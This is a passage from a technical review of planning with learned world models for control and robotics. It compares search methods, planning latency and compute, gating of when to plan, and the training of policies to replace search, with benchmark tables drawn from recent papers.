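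With neural networks, the test-time planner had a clearer advantage on new tasks. The agents learned to cross grids while avoiding lava, then faced unfamiliar grids. The test-time planner did significantly better at every difficulty level, because it could still look ahead to improve on what it had learned in training. When the tasks changed permanently, background planning also adapted more slowly, because its model kept generating experience resembling the old tasks.

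VPFlow makes a similar comparison on larger tasks. Hu and Xu train its policy to choose actions that lead to high values in the world model and to stay close to the recorded behaviour. The policy turns a vector of random noise into a short sequence of actions. The planner can search over the noise, which keeps its candidate actions close to the recorded ones, or over the actions themselves.

| How the agent acts | Mazes (12 datasets) | Robot arm (18 datasets) | All 30 |
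|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 57.5% | 8.3% | 28.0% |
| CEM over actions | 22.6% | 1.6% | 10.0% |
| CEM over noise | 53.2% | 31.5% | 40.2% |
| VPFlow's own search over noise | 72.2% | 38.7% | 52.1% |

Searching over actions did much worse than not searching, probably because it found actions whose values the model overestimated. VPFlow's search instead keeps several good noise vectors, tries small changes to each, and accepts only changes that improve the score. This search nearly doubled the policy's success rate.

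However, the policy may not have learned everything it could from the model. Its training also rewards imitation, which limits how far it can move towards higher-value actions. On the robot-arm datasets, it was weak compared with other policies. GCIQL, which has no world model, averages about 22% on the same 18 datasets, so more than a third of the search's 30-point gain there only made up for the policy's weakness.

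## Time, compute and deciding when to plan

Most simulated tests pause the world while the planner searches, so slow planning doesn't hurt the results, but the real world keeps changing during the search. The three main ways to shorten the wait are to reduce the compute each prediction needs, plan at fewer decisions, or train a network to produce what the search would have found.

### The cost of one decision

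A planner that searches by sampling, such as CEM, has a cost per decision of about

$$C = N \times H \times I \times W,$$

where $N$ is the number of candidates in each round, $H$ is the horizon in model steps, $I$ is the number of rounds and $W$ is the cost of predicting one step. LeWorldModel's default search uses 300 candidates, five steps and 30 rounds. As Nguyen, Xu and Huang calculate in *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026), that makes 9,000 candidate sequences and 45,000 predicted steps for a single plan.

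A graphics processor can predict the same step for all 300 candidates at once, but it has to predict each candidate's steps in order and score each round before starting the next. At least 5 × 30 = 150 model calls therefore have to run one after another. At 5 milliseconds per call, the search would take at least 0.75 seconds however many processors were available. The hardware also still has to make all 45,000 predictions, which use electricity, and once a batch fills the processor, extra candidates take extra time.

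Counting predictions can therefore exaggerate how much time a method saves. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) replaced the search with a trained network that needs only 20 predicted steps per plan, 2,250 times fewer than the search. On one NVIDIA L4 processor, whole episodes ran only 3 to 49 times faster. The search needed 150 sequential calls while LePlanner needed 20, and the episode times probably include work that both methods share, such as running the simulator.

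The table gives measured times for four planners. Assran and colleagues timed the first two in their robot experiments. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) timed LeWorldModel in *Fast-JEPA*, and Zou and colleagues timed MA-WAM.

| Planner | Search | Hardware | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos video generator | 80 candidates × 10 rounds × 1 step | RTX 4090 | About 4 minutes |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | 800 candidates × 10 rounds × 1 step | RTX 4090 | About 16 seconds |
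| LeWorldModel | CEM, for 25 actions | RTX PRO 6000 | 730 milliseconds |
| MA-WAM | 8 candidates, up to 8 steps | RTX 3090 | 428 milliseconds |

Cosmos took about 0.3 seconds per predicted step and V-JEPA 2-AC about 2 milliseconds. This difference in speed is the main argument for predicting in latent space. Planning times also correspond to different amounts of movement, because LeWorldModel's plan covers 25 actions, while V-JEPA 2-AC and MA-WAM plan again after every action.

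MA-WAM spends very little of its time on the world model. Scoring the eight candidates took 13.4 of the 428 milliseconds, and the policy took the rest to generate them one by one. Generating them in a batch was 4.2 to 6.0 times faster, which would cut the whole decision to roughly 80 to 110 milliseconds. A bigger processor helps little when small calculations have to wait for each other. Without batching, an A100, a much more expensive data-centre processor, took 474 milliseconds, longer than the RTX 3090.

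How much extra predictions help also depends on whether the planner uses them for longer rollouts or more frequent replanning. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that saw only the first observation succeeded in 23% of episodes with five-step rollouts and 36% with thirty-step rollouts, which took six times the compute. Keeping the five-step rollouts but replanning from a real observation at every step raised success only to 30%.

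### Predicting only where a plan ends

If the goal is an image, the planner needs only the last predicted state to score a plan. Fast-JEPA's world model therefore takes the current latent state and a whole sequence of action blocks, and predicts the final state in one call:

$$\hat{z}_{t+k} = f(z_t, a_t, \dots, a_{t+k-1}).$$

The model is trained on every length from one block to five, so it can also predict intermediate states. Fast-JEPA uses these to build a first plan. An action network outputs a block, the model predicts the resulting state, and the network then outputs the next block. CEM then tries 64 candidates close to this plan in each of two rounds. Scoring these candidates and the final average plan takes 129 predictions, and building the first plan takes four more. With step-by-step rollouts, the scoring alone would take 645.

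On Push-T, Reacher, the cube task and the two-room task, Fast-JEPA averaged 96.5% success in 11 milliseconds per plan. LeWorldModel averaged 82.4% in 730 milliseconds on the same hardware.

Skipping the rollout accounts for only a small part of that saving. When Zhang and colleagues restored step-by-step scoring, planning took 20.5 milliseconds instead of 10.8, and success hardly changed. Most of the saving comes from scoring 129 plans instead of thousands, which works only because the search starts from a good proposed plan. Without that plan, the same small search succeeded 68.2% of the time, while the proposed plan with no search succeeded 93.8% of the time. CriticJEPA's large savings in computation also came from learned proposals.

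Faster prediction matters more in a large search. An earlier model, Fast LeWorldModel, keeps the large search but predicts all the steps of a plan in parallel. It took 390 milliseconds, a little over half of LeWorldModel's time.

Endpoint prediction suits goals that depend only on the endpoint. If the robot has to keep a cup upright all the way, the planner also needs the intermediate states, and each one requires another call to Fast-JEPA. Fast-WAM is fast because it omits future frames altogether, but this leaves it with no predicted outcomes to compare.

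### Planning against the clock

The Fast-JEPA paper also introduces DynaGoal, a set of tests in which planning uses up time in the simulated world. It tests models trained on the four standard tasks without retraining them. In the Shift tests, the target moves or switches, or the door between the two rooms slides back and forth. A new plan in these tests takes effect only after the time spent computing it has passed. In the Deadline tests, planning and movement share one time limit.

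The table includes GC-IDM and INTACT, two networks that output actions without searching. GC-IDM's time covers 25 separate decisions, to match the 25 actions in the other plans.

| Controller | Planning time | Standard tasks | Shift | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 730 ms | 82.4% | 1.8% | 12.3% |
| Fast LeWorldModel | 390 ms | 83.3% | 5.6% | 20.8% |
| GC-IDM | 142 ms | 96.3% | 13.8% | 12.4% |
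| INTACT with a small search | 127 ms | 96.3% | 35.3% | 58.8% |
| INTACT | 26 ms | 95.6% | 56.3% | 75.3% |
| Fast-JEPA | 11 ms | 96.5% | 73.8% | 87.7% |

The two INTACT rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same trained weights. The search added about 100 milliseconds and raised success on the standard tasks by less than a point, but it lowered success by 21 points in the Shift tests and almost 17 in the Deadline tests.

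The deadlines are tight, though. Each goal is 25 recorded actions away, and carrying out 25 actions takes the entire time limit on three of the four tasks. On those three, a controller that spends any time planning has to reach the goal faster than the recording did. On the fourth, Reacher, 0.2 seconds are left over. The developers of the fastest planner chose these limits, which make planning time matter about as much as it could.

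Speed doesn't explain every result in the table. GC-IDM needs less than 6 milliseconds per action and still met few deadlines. It takes the number of remaining steps as an input, normally counting down from 50, so its actions may have been suited to a later arrival. In the Shift test with the sliding door, Fast-JEPA succeeded 85.3% of the time and INTACT 45.3%. The door takes 20 seconds per cycle, so a 12-millisecond difference in planning time can hardly explain the gap. Adding a search to INTACT didn't help there, so it isn't clear why Fast-JEPA did better.

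### Planning at some decisions and not others

Pan's Carnegie Mellon thesis, *Imagining Before Acting* (2026), describes ForesightIL, which adds best-of-$K$ selection to a fixed policy trained by imitation. It ranks the candidates with a value function that estimates the number of steps remaining. A gate predicts the world model's error from its internal activations, and ForesightIL runs the full planner only when the predicted error is high. It performed as well as planning at every step while planning about half as often and using as little as half the compute.

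Suppose the gate triggers a full plan at a share $p$ of decisions. The average cost is then

$$c_0 + p\,c_{\text{plan}},$$

where $c_0$ is the cost of running everything else, including the gate, at every step. With $p$ at one half, the saving can't exceed a factor of two, so ForesightIL's best case is close to the limit. The gate also does nothing for the slowest decisions. When it triggers a plan, the robot waits as long as it would have without a gate, so gating saves computation but can still miss a deadline.

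A gate that plans when predicted error is high uses the model when its predictions are least reliable. This may still help if high predicted error marks moments of contact or unfamiliar scenes, where the policy is also more likely to fail. But the error doesn't measure whether planning would improve the action. In the first RoboCasa experiment by Yuan and colleagues, only one state in eight had both successful and failing candidates. An ideal gate would plan only in those states.

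A gate can monitor the policy instead of the model. In *Back on Track* (2026), a monitor calls a planner when the policy is in trouble. The planner searches only for actions that lead back to states from which the policy can finish the task. It executes the first few and returns control to the monitor, which calls it again if the policy hasn't recovered. *Test-Time Planning for Robust Imitation* does something similar for driving. Language-model agents tend to be bad at deciding when to plan, and Qian and colleagues found that reluctance to call the simulator grew with a model's size or capability.

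The simplest way to plan less is to carry out more of each plan, and sometimes this also improves the result. On Push-T, Bansal and colleagues ran a CEM search with a horizon of five action blocks. It succeeded in 34% of trials when it replanned after every block and in 90% when it carried out all five. An agent that replans after every block can keep putting off its arrival at the goal because the step on which a plan is scored differs from the steps the agent carries out, a mismatch that Vesessook and Yang examined. LePlanner's training avoids this by rewarding the network for reaching the goal when the recording did and then staying there. LePlanner succeeded in 94% of trials when it replanned after every block.

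### Training a policy to replace the search

Amortisation moves search computation into training. In expert iteration, a planner improves on the policy's actions, the policy learns to imitate the improved actions, and the planner then starts from the better policy. MuZero, for example, uses search results as training targets.

In *Evaluating model-based planning and planner amortization for continuous control*, Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) measured how much of the planner's advantage the policy keeps. They used a simulated ant and a small humanoid robot with 20 joints. In the hardest task, the body had to reach a series of target poses drawn from thousands. During training, a planner chose about half of the actions by sampling 250 ten-step sequences around the policy's proposals.

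At first the policy learned only by shifting towards actions with high estimated values. On the pose tasks, the agent did much better with the planner than an agent trained without one, but its policy alone did no better than that agent. It had kept none of the advantage. The researchers suspect that the planner's behaviour was too different from the policy's own for this kind of learning. They then added an imitation term, which maximises

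$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

over the actions taken in training. With both terms, the policy performed as well without the planner as with it. Some of this gain had nothing to do with planning, because the imitation term also improved an agent that never planned.

The planner also needed the policy to propose actions. With only random proposals, it scored about 10 on the humanoid's pose task, even though it used the true simulator, 2,000 samples and a 30-step horizon. A well-trained agent scores about 730 on that task.

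Two of the newer systems don't imitate a planner. One of them, Nguyen and colleagues' GC-IDM network, learns from recordings in much the same way as GCBC, but works from LeWorldModel's latent states. It matched or beat CEM in seven of eight comparisons and was 100 to 130 times faster per decision. The speedup over a whole episode was smaller, with the time falling from 10.6 to 0.3 seconds on Push-T and from 12.0 to 1.4 seconds on Reacher.

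Sun, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *INTACT*, train the action network and the world model together. The network receives the current latent state and the desired change, $z_g - z_t$, and outputs a block of actions. It also practises on changes that really happened in one step, $z_{t+1} - z_t$. The same trained models can act with or without a search:

| How INTACT acts | Candidates per plan | Average success on four tasks |
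|---|---|---|
| Search without the action network | 9,000 | 80.9% |
| Action network alone | 0 | 95.3% |
| Large search using the action network | 9,000 | 93.8% |
| Small search around the network's plan | 384 | 96.9% |

The large search made the network's actions slightly worse, and the small one helped mainly on Push-T, where success rose from 85.8% to 92.2%. The action network took 2.9 to 5.5 milliseconds, and the large search took 1.48 seconds. (The 26 milliseconds in the DynaGoal comparison cover the complete planning step.)

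These tests suit imitation because the recordings are expert demonstrations and the goals are close by. They are also lenient. In a stricter version that corrected how Reacher compares angles, the action network's success on Reacher fell from 97.7% to 49.6%, and its average fell to 83.3%. The average for the search without the network fell to 65.5%, so the ranking stayed the same.

LePlanner is closer to a distilled search. Its network outputs a plan, the frozen world model predicts the outcome, and the network uses the prediction to correct the plan, three times in all. Training reduces the predicted distance to the goal and penalizes actions unlike the recorded ones. LePlanner beat CEM on all four tasks under the same test conditions.

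### When the goal or the dynamics change

GC-IDM and INTACT accept a new goal image, but unlike a search, they can't take on an extra penalty, such as one for entering a corner of the room. On Push-T, GC-IDM also did worse with distant goals, succeeding 94% of the time when they were five steps away and 70% when they were fifty steps away. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested INTACT on goals outside the demonstrations.

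Keeping the world model doesn't automatically solve this. Byravan and colleagues reused a policy from one task, such as walking forward, to propose actions in another, such as reaching poses. Learning was slower and final performance was worse because the old proposals were too narrow. Reusing the world model brought little benefit even when the task stayed the same, because the planner still lacked good proposals and a good model couldn't make up for that.

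A change in the dynamics is harder for a policy to handle. If a repair reverses a motor so that the command for left moves the arm right, a fixed policy will still send the left command to move left. An agent with a world model can correct the model from what it observes, as JEPA-TTT does, and search with the corrected predictions. Retraining the policy would require new demonstrations or a planner running in the corrected model. Fast-JEPA would fall between the two. A corrected model would score its candidates properly, but they would all be close to a plan from the old action network. DynaGoal changes goals and doors but not the effects of actions, so it doesn't test this kind of change.

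How often such changes happen determines whether amortisation saves computation overall. GC-IDM takes about 20 minutes to train for each environment and saves about 10 seconds per episode on Push-T, so the time saved matches the training time after roughly 120 episodes. If the network needs retraining more often than every 120 episodes, searching every time uses less computation.
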